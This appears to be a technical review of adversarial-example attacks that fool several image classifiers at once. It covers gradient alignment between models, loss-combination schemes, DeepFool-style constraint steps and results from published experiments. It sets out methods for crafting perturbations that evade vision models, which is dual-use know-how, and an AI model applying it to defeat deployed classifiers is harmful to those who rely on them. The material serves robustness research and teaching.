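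When the target labels differ, no real image provides a similar upper bound. To get 8 from model A and 5 from model B, the attacker needs an image on which A ranks 8 above 5 and B ranks 5 above 8. A clear picture of an 8 works on A but fails on B. The more closely the models agree, the fewer such images there are. If a solution exists, its L2 distortion on MNIST is at most 28, because each of the 784 pixels can change by at most 1.

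On ImageNet models, Megyeri and colleagues found the smallest perturbations when all models had to agree on a wrong label. This fits the argument, but some of the reduction came from the choice of label, because their attack could choose among ten likely labels for that pattern, while the harder patterns fixed every label in advance. When they instead fixed the shared label as the one the models together ranked least likely, the attack required more distortion than with the flexible shared label. A pattern of unlikely labels chosen to conflict with each other was not consistently harder than this fixed shared label. The distortion needed for a shared label therefore has an upper limit, but it can still be large if the label is badly chosen.

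### Angles between real gradients

The √n formula depends heavily on how closely the models' gradients align, which Liu and colleagues measured for five ImageNet models (three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet). For each of 100 images, they computed every model's gradient and the cosine between each pair of gradients. The average cosines for the ten pairs ranged from 0.01 to 0.04, and the highest was for the two deepest ResNets. Their mean is 0.021, which gives 2.15 boundary distances for five models when put into the formula, slightly below the 2.24 for perpendicular directions.

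An alignment of 0.02 is small but probably not due to chance. Two random directions in a space of 150,000 dimensions have a cosine of around 0.003, positive or negative, and all ten averages were positive. Chance could produce somewhat larger values than 0.003, though, because the gradients at neighbouring pixels aren't independent. If the alignment stayed at 0.021 as models were added, the smallest perturbation that fools them all would not exceed 6.9 boundary distances.

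These gradients describe how to lower the true label's probability, so they are relevant to an attacker who will accept any wrong label, but they don't give the alignment for a particular label pattern. The transfer results suggest that alignment is also low for a shared target label. When Liu and colleagues attacked one model with a root-mean-square change of about 23, the other models gave the target label on at most 4% of images. Raising the change to about 31 barely increased transfer.

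Low alignment also helps to explain why small untargeted perturbations rarely transfer. If two models' boundaries are equally far away and their alignment is 0.02, then by the linear estimate an attacker who follows one model's gradient has to go 50 times that distance to reach the other's boundary. In the same experiments, perturbations with root-mean-square changes of 1.2 to 1.6 left each of the other models correct on 84% to 100% of images. At about 23, they were correct on only 5% to 39%. Transfer at the larger size doesn't necessarily contradict the linear estimate. Megyeri and colleagues fooled single ImageNet models, though not the same ones, with changes of 0.2 or less, and 50 times that is at most 10, which is well below 23.

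Liu and colleagues suggest that one-step attacks on several models are weak because the combined gradient is almost perpendicular to each model's own gradient. The geometry only partly supports this, because the average of four perpendicular gradients of equal length is at 60 degrees to each of them (a cosine of 0.5). The explanation works better if one of these gradients is much longer than the rest, since the average is then nearly perpendicular to the others.

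More recent figures come from small, specialised models. *FlyHack* (2026) compares 50 vision models based on a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons, with six ordinary convolutional networks. The average cosine between gradients was 0.14 among the connectome models and −0.08 between convolutional networks of the same size trained from different random starts. For an average cosine of 0.14, the formula gives a distance of about 2.5 boundary distances to fool all 50 connectome models. The negative figure comes from only a few pairs, and it can't hold for every pair in a set of 14 or more gradients.

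In the same experiment, gradient angles predicted transfer poorly. When the researchers scaled each perturbation to the smallest bound that fooled its source model, it transferred in 15% of cases between connectome models and 29% between same-size convolutional networks, even though the connectome models had better-aligned gradients. At a fixed budget, the connectome models had the higher transfer rate, 61% compared with 50%. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that more similar networks tend to share more successful attacks, but that the correlation isn't consistently strong across architectures and attacks.

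### Shared boundaries despite different gradients

A gradient describes a model only near the original image. To see what happens further away, Liu and colleagues moved a photograph of an anemone fish along VGG-16's gradient and along a random perpendicular direction, then mapped the labels that all five models gave on this plane. The regions where the models gave the true label had closely matching boundaries, although the models' gradients were almost perpendicular to one another. Along VGG-16's gradient, the first wrong label from each of the three ResNets was "orange".

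The map also shows where the linear approximation fails. Moving backwards along the gradient took the image out of the true label's region much sooner than moving in the random direction. If VGG-16 were linear, moving backwards would have made it more confident in the true label, and its answer would never have changed. The gradient at the starting point therefore no longer describes the model at these distances.

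Boundaries lie close together on MNIST as well. Tramèr and colleagues attacked an undefended neural network and found its boundary at an average L2 distance of 1.64 along the attack direction. A second undefended network's boundary was on average 0.32 away along the same line. Fooling both networks by continuing in that direction therefore takes an average distance of at most 1.96, an increase of up to 20%, compared with 41% for two perpendicular linear models. When the second network was trained on adversarial examples, its boundary was 0.63 away, an increase of up to 38%. These figures cover only one direction, and the best joint perturbation might be smaller. The gaps were much larger when the attack started from a support vector machine, which the researchers attributed to how their implementation handles multiple classes.

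The same work estimates how many independent ways there are to fool two models at once. For each MNIST image, the researchers looked for perpendicular perturbations of length 5 that fooled one fully connected network, then tested them on a deeper one. They found an average of 44 per image, of which 25 also fooled the deeper network. Random mixtures of these perturbations, scaled to length 5, fooled the first network 99% of the time and the deeper one 89%. With two convolutional networks, the averages fell to 15 and 2.2, but random mixtures fooled the first network 80% of the time and the second 63%.

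With twenty-five shared directions, an attacker has a lot of freedom to fool a third or fourth model. But a perturbation of length 5 is about three times the boundary distance of 1.64 measured on a similar network, and any wrong label counted as a success. The experiment shows that many shared perturbations exist at this length, but not that the smallest one is short.

MNIST may also be unusually favourable to the attacker. The 2024 survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* compares the 25-dimensional result with the ImageNet findings and suggests that only models trained on small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10 learn similar weights.

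Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that an untargeted attack with a large budget may fool many models by damaging the image, without finding any direction the models share. They prefer an L∞ budget of 4/255 to the common 16/255. Liu and colleagues used even larger perturbations in their transfer tests, but random noise of about the same size left the five models correct on 67% to 86% of images. General damage to the image therefore explains some of the transfer on ImageNet, but probably not most of it.

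### The number of class regions near an image

Many label patterns seem to be achievable with some perturbation because neural networks divide the space around an image into an enormous number of regions. Fort estimates this number from attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, in which a single perturbation made the network classify each of about 160 images as its own randomly chosen label.

The estimate comes from a simple counting model. Suppose N regions surround each image, and a perturbation that moves the image into one of them has a 1/C chance of producing the intended label, where C is the number of labels. The chance of producing the intended labels for all n images is then 1/Cⁿ, so N must be around Cⁿ for at least one perturbation to work. With 1,000 labels and 160 images, N is around 10⁴⁸⁰. Fort states only the order of magnitude, with an exponent in the hundreds.

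This experiment has the same form as a joint attack, because adding one perturbation to 160 images and reading one network's 160 outputs is like adding it to one image and reading the outputs of 160 classifiers. If several real models placed their class regions as independently as one model does around different images, there would be a perturbation to produce almost any combination of labels on a moderate number of models. But real models of the same task agree on most images, so their regions aren't independent. This should make it easier to find a perturbation that gives them all the same label, and harder to find one that gives them different labels.

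A perturbation that works may exist but be large. The largest pixel changes in Fort's multi-attacks were well above the common budget of 8/255, even at high resolution. A plane through the image also crosses few label regions. On the plane that Liu and colleagues mapped, each model gave only 9 to 21 of the 1,000 possible labels. An attack that moves along one or two fixed directions will therefore miss most combinations of labels, whatever its budget.

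Fort also tested groups of models by averaging the scores of up to ten small networks trained on CIFAR-10. As the group grew, adding the same perturbation to 128 images could make the group assign the attacker's chosen labels to fewer of them. This agrees with the idea that additional models leave the attacker less freedom in choosing a perturbation, although the attack had to fool only the average, not each network.

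### The effect of image size

More input values give an attacker more directions to combine, so the extra distortion that added constraints require might depend on resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested single models on three image sets, each scaled to four sizes from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400. They measured the mean squared change per input value that an untargeted attack needed to succeed on 90% of images. From the smallest size to the largest, the change needed to fool the most robust model at each size fell by a factor of about 6 on food photographs, 15 on pictures of vegetable seeds and 22 on AI-generated images.

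Larger images were easier to attack in the sense that each pixel had to change less. But the largest images have 39 times as many input values, and converting the figures shows that total L2 distortion rose by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.7.

The researchers then tested targeted attacks, which add constraints even on a single model because the chosen label must score higher than every other label. At 64 × 64, the average targeted attack required 1.9 to 2.0 times the L2 distortion of an untargeted one. At 400 × 400, the ratio was 1.5 for the seeds and 1.6 for the food, but still about 2 for the AI-generated images. The hardest target label required 1.8 to 2.5 times the untargeted distortion at the largest size.

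They also prove that if each label's region fills at least a fraction V of pixel space, and each class of images is spread out smoothly enough, requiring a particular label adds an L2 distance of roughly √(ln(1/V)/π) to the theoretical bound. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the formula doesn't depend on the number of pixels. With V = 1/1,000, the extra distance is about 1.5. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, that changes each colour value by about one step out of 255.

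The proof uses only the size of the attacker's target region, so it extends to several models. If m models each had C label regions of equal size, and these were statistically independent across models, the region for one combination of labels would fill a fraction 1/Cᵐ of pixel space. The extra distance would be √(m·ln C/π), which grows as the square root of the number of models, as the linear formula does for perpendicular gradients. For six ImageNet models it would be 3.6. If the models tended to agree, the regions where they give the same label would be larger and the regions where they give conflicting labels smaller, so the extra distance would be shorter for shared labels and longer for conflicting ones.

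Real images, however, don't meet the theorem's conditions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that each class occupies a tiny part of pixel space, which shrinks at least exponentially as the number of inputs grows. When they put their measurements into the earlier theorem for untargeted attacks, the lower bound on the probability of finding an adversarial example was negative, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. They leave open whether the distortion needed per pixel falls because of the geometry of large spaces, the images or the networks.

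## Attacks that add the models' losses together

Gradient descent can search through thousands of pixel values, but it minimises a single number and can't by itself enforce a separate constraint for each model. The simplest attacks therefore turn each constraint into a penalty and add the penalties to the distortion. These attacks extend easily to any number of models, but combining the penalties poorly can make the perturbation much larger than necessary.

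### The Carlini-Wagner penalty

For one model, let G(x + r) be the highest score of any other label minus the score of the target label. The model outputs the target label once G drops to zero. The L2 attack of Carlini and Wagner minimises

‖r‖² + c · max(G(x + r), −κ)

The first term is the squared distortion, and the second is the attack loss multiplied by a constant c. The loss falls until the target label leads by a safety margin of κ points and is flat after that, so the attack gains nothing from a larger lead. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways to keep pixels between 0 and 1 during the search. The attacker can clip them after each step, or write each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and search over w, since tanh lies between −1 and 1.

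Whether the attack works depends on c. Suppose a linear model's boundary is 3 units away, its G falls by 1 for each unit the image moves towards the boundary, and κ = 0. Moving a distance t adds t² to the total and subtracts ct, so the attack stops at t = c/2. With c = 2, it stops after 1 unit and fails. With c = 6, it reaches the boundary, and any larger c gives the same perturbation because the loss is flat beyond the boundary.

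This threshold differs between images and an attacker doesn't know it in advance, so the attacker usually runs a binary search, raising c after a failure, lowering it after a success, and keeping the smallest successful perturbation. The perturbation found this way can be tiny. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner fooled the ImageNet network Inception v3 by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

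A binary search assumes that the attack fails below some value and succeeds above it, which isn't always true of real networks. When Liu and colleagues moved an image along VGG-16's gradient, ResNet-152 switched between wrong and correct labels several times before it stayed wrong. For this reason, they searched over distance in small steps. A search over c could have the same problem.

### One loss for each model

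With m models, there is still only one perturbation, so the distortion appears once. Each model contributes its own loss:

‖r‖² + c · [λ₁ max(G₁(x + r), −κ) + … + λₘ max(Gₘ(x + r), −κ)]

Here Gᵢ uses model i's target label, so the same formula handles shared and different target labels. In a plain sum, the weights λᵢ are all 1. With κ = 0, the summed loss is zero exactly when every model outputs its target label. With a positive margin, the sum can be negative even when the attack has failed on one of the models. For example, losses of −5 and 3 add up to −2. The attacker therefore has to check each model's output separately.

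*Multi-Targeted Adversarial Example in Evasion Attack on Deep Neural Network* is an early attack of this general type. It changes an image to maximise the probability that each model gives to its own target label. The abstract reports a 100% success rate on MNIST, which supports the claim that one image can be made to receive different target labels from some set of MNIST networks. The abstract doesn't state the distortion, the exact objective, or the number of models or iterations.

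In the follow-up, Kwon, Yoon and Choi (2019) acknowledge that the method's overall success falls as the number of target models rises, so the 100% figure can't hold for sets of every size. They therefore let the attacker give important models a larger weight, which raises success on those models but lowers it on the others. Their average distortion for targeted attacks is 2.2 times what Carlini and Wagner measured on a single MNIST network, but this ratio doesn't measure how much distortion the extra models add, because the 2019 abstract gives neither the norm nor the number of models. Khan and colleagues also adapted the Carlini-Wagner attack to several models, some of which had to keep classifying the image correctly.

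### Combining probabilities, scores or losses

An attacker can combine models by averaging their probabilities, their scores (often called logits), or their losses. In the first two cases, the attacker computes a single loss from the average. The choice affects which model has the most influence on the perturbation.

Suppose there are two labels, and model A already gives the target label a probability of 0.9, while model B gives it 0.001. Each model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the target label. The table shows how fast the combined loss falls as each model's score lead for the target label rises, which measures how hard the attack pushes on that model.

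| What the attacker averages | Push on A (already fooled) | Push on B (not fooled) | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.100 | 0.001 | 1% |
| Scores | 0.457 | 0.457 | 50% |
| Losses | 0.050 | 0.500 | 91% |

An attack that averages the models' probabilities puts almost all its effort into model A, which it has already fooled. The average is 0.45, and the quickest way to raise it is to increase A's probability further. An attack that averages losses concentrates on model B, which it has not yet fooled, because B's loss of 6.9 is far larger than A's loss of 0.1.

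Kurakin and colleagues' report on the NIPS 2017 competition provides some evidence on this choice. Teams submitted attacks on ImageNet-type classifiers they had not seen, with L∞ budgets between 4 and 16 out of 255. Several leading teams computed their perturbations on a group of known models. FatFingers, which placed third in the targeted track, found that averaging the models' losses worked better than averaging their probabilities for the same number of iterations. They also point out that the average loss is never smaller than the loss of the averaged probabilities (3.5 against 0.8 in the example), so reducing the average loss also lowers an upper bound on the other loss.

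TsAIL, the team that won both attack tracks, averaged the models' scores. They argued that scores preserve the logarithmic relationships between a model's predictions and so give the attack more detail to exploit. They also added momentum, which carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps, so their win doesn't show which of the two ideas helped more.

In the joint problem, averaging the scores lets a lead in one model offset a deficit in another. If the target label leads by 6 points in model A and trails by 4 in model B, it leads by 1 point on average. A Carlini-Wagner loss on the averaged scores would then be satisfied even though B is not fooled. Separate losses would leave a penalty of 4 points on B.

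Teams had little reason to worry about this, because the competition averaged each attack's success over all the defences. TsAIL's untargeted attack scored 78% on average but only 14% against the defence it did worst on. The runner-up, Sangxia, also averaged 78% after rounding, but its worst result was 34%. In the targeted track, every attack scored zero against at least one defence, so none fooled all the defences at once.

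Even when the attacker knew the models, one perturbation did not always fool all of them. Sangxia's attack averaged the losses of seven classifiers. Kurakin and colleagues report success rates between 83.7% and 96.7% for five of them at a budget of 16/255. These rates imply that the attack fooled all five at once on between 53% and 84% of images.

TsAIL also changed the number of models with the budget, using two in its targeted attack when the budget was below 8/255 and five when it was larger. Kurakin and colleagues don't give the reason, but the choice fits the idea that a small perturbation can't fool many models at once.

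### Where a plain sum wastes distortion

For example, two linear models might have perpendicular gradients, with model A's boundary 1 unit away and model B's 3 units away. Each model's G falls by 1 point per unit moved towards its boundary. The smallest perturbation that fools both models moves 1 unit towards A's boundary and 3 units towards B's, so its L2 distortion is √10, or about 3.16.

If the loss is a plain sum with no cutoff, the attack moves the image c/2 units in each direction. Fooling A requires c = 2 and fooling B requires c = 6, but the same c applies to both models. The attack must therefore use c = 6, which moves the image 3 units in A's direction, 2 more than fooling A requires.

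| Attack | Smallest c that works | Movement for A | Movement for B | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, no cutoff | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4.24 |
| Cutoff at the boundary (κ = 0) | 6 | 1 | 3 | 3.16 |
| Cutoff half a point past it (κ = 0.5) | 6 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.35 |
| No cutoff, B's weight tripled | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3.16 |

Attacking the plain sum of the losses takes 34% more distortion than necessary, and either remedy removes the excess. A cutoff at the boundary stops the push on A as soon as A is fooled, so the higher c affects only B. A margin can help a perturbation survive rounding or transfer, but it adds back some of the distortion. At c = 7 or more, the attack with κ = 0.5 also pushes B half a point too far and needs a distortion of 3.81.

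The waste can be much worse if the models' scores have different scales. Suppose A's G falls by 10 points per unit instead of 1. Without a cutoff, the attack moves 30 units for A before B crosses, so the distortion is about 30. With a cutoff, it is still 3.16.

When the added models are easy to fool, an experiment that attacks a plain sum of losses could report that they require much more distortion when they actually require almost none. Suppose one model's boundary is at distance D from the image, the other models' boundaries are much closer, and the directions to the boundaries are all perpendicular. The minimum distortion then stays near D however many models there are. Without a cutoff, the plain-sum attack moves the image D units in every model's direction, so its distortion grows as D√n, just as the linear formula predicts for n equally difficult models.

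Most practical losses are neither flat nor constant after a model is fooled, and some behave worse than the one in the example. For an untargeted attack on a two-label model, the table gives the push on the true label's score at three values of p, the probability the model assigns to that label.

| What the attack does | p = 0.99 (confident) | p = 0.50 (at the boundary) | p = 0.01 (fooled) |
|---|---|---|---|
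| Raises −log p | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Lowers −log(1 − p) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Lowers the true label's lead, with a cutoff at zero | 1 | switches off | 0 |

Raising −log p, the ordinary training loss, pushes hardest on models that have already failed and hardly at all on confident ones. Sangxia's attack used this loss. The team noticed that keeping undefended networks the attack had already fooled helped little in later rounds, so they changed the set of models from one round to the next. FatFingers dropped a model from the sum whenever its loss was small enough. Both methods are rough versions of a cutoff. For untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues used the loss −log(1 − p), which shrinks by itself once a model is fooled. The usual targeted loss, −log of the target label's probability, also shrinks but never reaches zero.

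Weights are harder to use than a cutoff because the right ones depend on the image. In the linear case, they have to match how strongly each constraint binds, and a model that adds no distortion should have a weight of zero. In the earlier example with boundary distances of 1 and 0.3 and an alignment of 0.5, the more fragile model adds no distortion, but a plain sum without a cutoff still gives it equal weight, which raises the distortion from 1 to 1.15. An attacker can set the weights by hand, as Kwon and colleagues do, or use a min-max attack that adjusts them as it runs.

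With linear models and a cutoff, the weights stop mattering once c is large enough, but this probably doesn't hold fully for real networks. A large c makes the distortion term almost irrelevant in the early steps, so the attack may move toward a distant region that fools all the models and miss a closer one. A fooled model can also return to the true label while the attack works on another model, which makes its loss active again. Keeping the smallest successful perturbation from the whole run reduces the effect of these problems.

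### What Liu and colleagues measured on ImageNet

Liu and colleagues attacked every group of four from their five ImageNet models and tested transfer on the fifth. Their formula for the targeted attack averages the four models' probabilities and adds λ times the distortion, but they set λ to zero in all their experiments with this kind of attack. The objective therefore didn't penalize large perturbations, and the perturbation's size depended mostly on the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves. They used a rate of 4 for the single-model attacks with large steps and 8 for each model in a group.

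| Attack | Models attacked | Root-mean-square change, out of 255 | Success on each attacked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, small steps | 1 | 1.2–1.6 | 100% |
| Untargeted, large steps | 1 | 22.5–23.8 | 100% |
| Untargeted, large steps | 4 | 17.2–17.8 | 100% |
| Targeted, large steps | 1 | 22.9–23.6 | 100% |
| Targeted, large steps | 4 | 29.7–31.1 | 63–99% |

The smallest perturbation that fools a set of models never shrinks when the attacker adds another model. In the untargeted runs with large steps, fooling four models took about a quarter less distortion than fooling one, so the single-model figures must be above the minimum, and the small-step runs show by how much. The four-model figure is still an upper limit, since a distortion of about 17 was enough to fool four networks on all 100 test images.

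In the targeted rows, distortion rises by about a third, from 23 to 31 at most, but success falls. When VGG-16 was left out, each of the other four models gave the target label on 63% to 78% of images, so joint success was at most 63%. Leaving out GoogLeNet gave a better result, with joint success somewhere between 59% and 83%. Fooling four models on every image would presumably have taken a different attack, a larger change, or both.

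Most of the failures were near misses. On at least 99% of images, the target label was among each attacked model's five most probable labels. Liu and colleagues suggest that the attack failed on some images because nothing in the objective directly required any individual model to output the target label. Averaged probabilities have this weakness in the example above, but the procedure Liu and colleagues used would have reduced it, because they computed a separate update for each model and then added the four updates. They computed each update with the optimiser Adam, which rescales gradients by their recent size. A loss with a cutoff for each model might have turned some of the near misses into successes, but they didn't test one.

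In another experiment, they came closer to finding the minimum distortion for two models. For each image, they followed VGG-16's gradient in small steps until they reached a point that fooled both VGG-16 and ResNet-152. A root-mean-square change below 81 was enough on every image, or below 87 when they moved each pixel by the same amount in the direction of the gradient's sign. Both figures are for the hardest image and for a direction that ignores ResNet-152's gradient. An attack that used both gradients could need much less distortion.

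### Generators trained on several networks

Attackers can also use summed losses to train a generator. Training takes time, but afterwards the generator needs no gradients from the models it attacks. The two experiments below made universal perturbations, so each perturbation had to work on many images as well as several models. Both fixed the norm in advance, so adding models could lower the success rate but not increase the distortion.

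In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) train a generator on a sum of the models' losses, weighted according to how difficult each model is to fool. They set the perturbation's L2 norm at 2,000 on the 0 to 255 scale, or about 5 steps per colour value in a 224 × 224 image. The table gives the fooling rate, the share of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images on which the perturbation changed a model's label.

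| Networks used in training | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 93.9% | 89.6% | 52.2% |
| VGG-19 | 88.0% | 94.9% | 49.0% |
| VGG-16 and VGG-19 | 90.5% | 90.1% | 54.1% |

Joint training lowered the fooling rate by 3.4 points on VGG-16 and 4.8 points on VGG-19, compared with training a separate generator for each network. The generator trained only on VGG-16 already fooled VGG-19 on 89.6% of images, and adding VGG-19 to the training raised that rate by only half a point. VGG-16 and VGG-19 have similar designs, so the experiment is close to a best case for transfer and provides little evidence about less similar networks.

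*NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2017) used a more varied set of seven ImageNet networks, including CaffeNet, GoogLeNet and two ResNets. Its generator turns ten random numbers into a universal perturbation that changes no pixel value by more than 10 out of 255. When the generator was trained on the plain sum of the seven networks' losses, the average fooling rate was 80.1%, compared with 88.0% when each network had its own generator. The drop ranged from 3.8 percentage points on VGG-16 to 11.4 on ResNet-152.

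Some of that drop may come from how the joint generator was trained, rather than from the difficulty of fooling seven networks. Memory limits forced Mopuri and colleagues to train it on smaller batches of images. Their loss also rewards variety among the perturbations, which competes with fooling the networks. On ResNet-50 alone, cutting the weight on variety to a tenth raised the fooling rate from 86.6% to 89.0%.

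The joint generator still did better across the set than any generator trained on one network. The best single-network generator, trained on VGG-19, fooled the seven networks 72.6% of the time on average and 65.4% of the time on its worst network. The joint generator's worst result was 73.7%, on VGG-16. It therefore fooled all seven networks at once on at most 73.7% of images, and the separate rates don't rule out that it never did so.

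## Attacks that treat each model as a constraint

Attacks that add the models' losses can use more distortion than necessary. An attacker can instead treat each model as a separate inequality, estimate the distance to each model's decision boundary, and compute a step that satisfies all the inequalities at once. Megyeri and colleagues do this by extending DeepFool, an attack on a single model.

### DeepFool's step for one model

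Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, begin with a linear classifier that has two labels and chooses between them by the sign of f(x) = w · x + b. The nearest point on the boundary lies straight along w, so the shortest perturbation that reaches it is

r = −f(x)·w/‖w‖²

which has length |f(x)|/‖w‖. With more labels, DeepFool computes this distance for every wrong label and moves to the nearest boundary. Suppose the true label leads label P by 6 points and label Q by 4, and the gradients of those two leads have lengths 3 and 1. The boundaries are then 2 and 4 units away, so the attack moves towards P even though Q has the higher score.

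For a neural network, DeepFool makes a linear approximation at the current image, steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats from the new image until the label changes. The steps often end on the network's actual boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen the final perturbation by 2% to cross it. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, while the penalty method of Szegedy and colleagues took more than 50 seconds and found slightly larger perturbations. DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, as the earlier comparison with Carlini and Wagner's attack showed.

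*Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) points out that DeepFool is untargeted. An attacker can easily add a target by taking the same kind of step towards the boundary between the target label and the label that currently scores highest.

### Several boundaries at once

Megyeri and colleagues approximate every model as linear at the current image. In the notation used earlier, model i has a boundary distance dᵢ and a direction wᵢ of length 1, and the best step solves

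minimise ‖r‖² subject to w₁ · r ≥ d₁, …, wₘ · r ≥ dₘ

This is a quadratic programme, meaning a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Standard software can solve it, but Megyeri and colleagues chose not to, because an attack may need many such solutions and because, as explained earlier, the linear constraints can contradict each other. They approximate the answer and repeat:

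1. For each label pattern the attacker would accept, estimate the smallest step that satisfies every model.
2. Keep the shortest of these steps.
3. If it is longer than a fixed cap η, shorten it to η.
4. Add it to the image, and stop if the models now output an acceptable pattern.

Each round takes one forward and one backward pass through every model for every acceptable pattern. With six models and ten patterns, that is 120 passes.

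They tried three ways of estimating the step, all of which leave out models that already give their target label. The distances below are those remaining at the current image.

- MAX takes the DeepFool step for the model with the largest remaining distance and ignores the others until the next round.
- AVG moves in the average of the models' directions, weighted by their remaining distances. The step is as long as the largest distance, because no shorter step could reach that boundary.
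- PINV finds the shortest step that lands exactly on every boundary at once, so it replaces each "at least" with "equals". The name comes from the pseudo-inverse, the matrix operation that solves these equations.

Two of the printed formulas appear to contain errors that would affect an implementation. With the paper's definition of wᵢ, the printed steps move away from the target label. The printed pseudo-inverse, (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ, is for systems with more equations than unknowns, but here there are far more pixels (unknowns) than models (equations). Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *JMA*, give the correct form, Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹.

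### Two worked examples

Suppose model A's boundary is 1 unit away, model B's is 0.3 units away, and their alignment is 0.9. MAX moves the image 1 unit in A's direction, which also moves it 0.9 units in B's direction, past B's boundary. The total distortion is 1, the smallest that can fool both models.

PINV does worse here because it has to land exactly on B's boundary, and the step that fools A carries the image 0.6 units past it. To correct the overshoot, PINV moves 3.84 units in A's direction and 3.16 units opposite B's, which gives a perturbation of length √((1 + 0.09 − 0.54)/0.19), or about 1.70.

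Suppose both boundaries are 1 unit away and the alignment is 0.5. MAX first moves 1 unit in A's direction, which takes the image halfway to B's boundary, and then moves 0.5 units in B's direction. The combined perturbation has length √(1 + 0.25 + 0.5), or about 1.32. The second step pushes the image 0.25 units further past A's boundary than necessary. PINV moves two-thirds of a unit in each direction, for a distortion of about 1.15, which is the smallest possible.

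| Example | MAX | AVG | PINV | Smallest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances 1 and 0.3, alignment 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| Distances 1 and 1, alignment 0.5 | 1.32 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

PINV is optimal when every model's constraint is binding, and MAX is optimal when fooling the farthest model also fools the rest. AVG comes close to the optimum in both examples but takes more steps. In the second example, its first step leaves the image 0.13 units short of each boundary, and each later step covers about 87% of the remaining distance.

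### Why a step cap helps

A linear approximation can overshoot. Suppose that after the image moves t units towards a model's boundary, the true label's lead is 10 − (t + 1)². The lead starts at 9 and initially falls by 2 points per unit, so DeepFool takes a step of 4.5 units. But the lead falls faster as the image moves, and the boundary is only 2.16 units away. If each step is limited to 1 unit, the attack recalculates the slope along the way and stops just past the boundary after three steps, at 2.17 units.

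With several models, capping the step size helps even when the approximation is exact. In the second example, MAX wasted distortion by going to A's boundary before accounting for B. If each step is at most 0.25 units, MAX alternates between the two models and finishes with a distortion of 1.19 instead of 1.32, though it takes six steps instead of two. A cap doesn't reduce PINV's distortion on linear models. Each shortened step reduces all the distances in the same proportion, so the attack keeps its direction and ends at the same point.

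### Solving the linear problem exactly

The exact solution of the quadratic programme always has the form

r = λ₁w₁ + λ₂w₂ + … + λₘwₘ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

where λᵢ is zero for any model whose constraint isn't binding. These are the weights that an attacker who sums the models' losses would like to know in advance. They are 1 and 0 in the first example and two-thirds each in the second. PINV allows negative weights, and the −3.16 in the first example is what made it expensive. If all of PINV's weights are zero or positive, PINV's answer is the exact one.

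Finding non-negative weights like these is a non-negative least-squares problem, which fast algorithms can solve. Tondi and colleagues use one in JMA, a targeted attack on a single network. JMA requires the target label to beat every other label, so a network with 1,000 labels gives 999 constraints. The attack of Megyeri and colleagues compares each target label only with its strongest rival. If a different label becomes the strongest rival, the next round uses that label instead.

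The exact solution takes little computation here, since six models with one constraint each leave only six weights to find, while even a single pattern needs 12 network passes. Contradictory constraints are a better reason for caution than speed. JMA also sometimes fails when the gradients of a network's outputs stop being independent of one another.

An exact answer to the linear problem also doesn't guarantee the smallest perturbation on a real network. On a traffic-sign classifier, JMA succeeded on more images than Carlini and Wagner's attack, but with larger distortion. When a full step fails, JMA takes a small step in the same direction and recalculates. After a success, it searches back along the last step for the point where the label changed. Megyeri and colleagues could have added this search to their attack with little extra computation, and it would remove some of the overshoot.

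JMA's tests on networks that output many yes-or-no labels are closer to the joint problem, because each output adds a constraint. JMA had to reverse chosen labels out of 20 (person, car, dog and so on) and leave the rest unchanged. Against one network, it succeeded on 95% of images when reversing five randomly chosen labels, nearly 90% with ten, and 26% with all 20. Against three other architectures, it reversed ten labels on every image. There were always 20 constraints, so the difficulty depends on how many the original image violates.

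Megyeri and colleagues took PINV from earlier work on this kind of network. According to Tondi and colleagues, that earlier attack often leads to very large distortions, but on separate ImageNet models PINV did almost as well as the alternatives. The results may differ because the outputs of a single network share most of their layers, so their gradients overlap and PINV's weights are more likely to be negative. Another possible reason is that the earlier attack worked on probabilities, whose gradients can be close to zero.

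All of this assumes the L2 norm. Under L∞, the step towards a single boundary changes every pixel by the same amount, and the joint problem becomes a linear programme, which is also easy to solve. Megyeri and colleagues tested only L2, so it isn't known how their results would change under L∞.

### Eight nearly identical models

Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity, in *Attacking Model Sets with Adversarial Examples*, tested an early version of the attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in 2020. Each set contained eight networks with the same structure and training data but different strengths of regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training, ranging from none to deliberately too much. They used three MNIST sets, with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden neurons, and one set of small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10.

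This version works like MAX without a step cap, and it also chooses the shared wrong label. For each label, it finds the model farthest from predicting that label, then picks the label for which that distance is smallest. If the models' distances are 1, 2 and 5 for label 8, and 3, 3 and 3 for label 5, the attack moves towards label 5.

Megyeri and colleagues ran the attack against all eight models together and in a selective form that fooled one model without fooling the other seven. It succeeded on every image except in the smallest MNIST set, where 0.2% to 3.5% of attacks failed, depending on the models targeted. They describe the joint perturbations as very similar in size to those DeepFool needed for one model. On CIFAR-10, they say that fooling all eight took somewhat more distortion than the selective attacks, but less than 1.5% of the pixel range per input.

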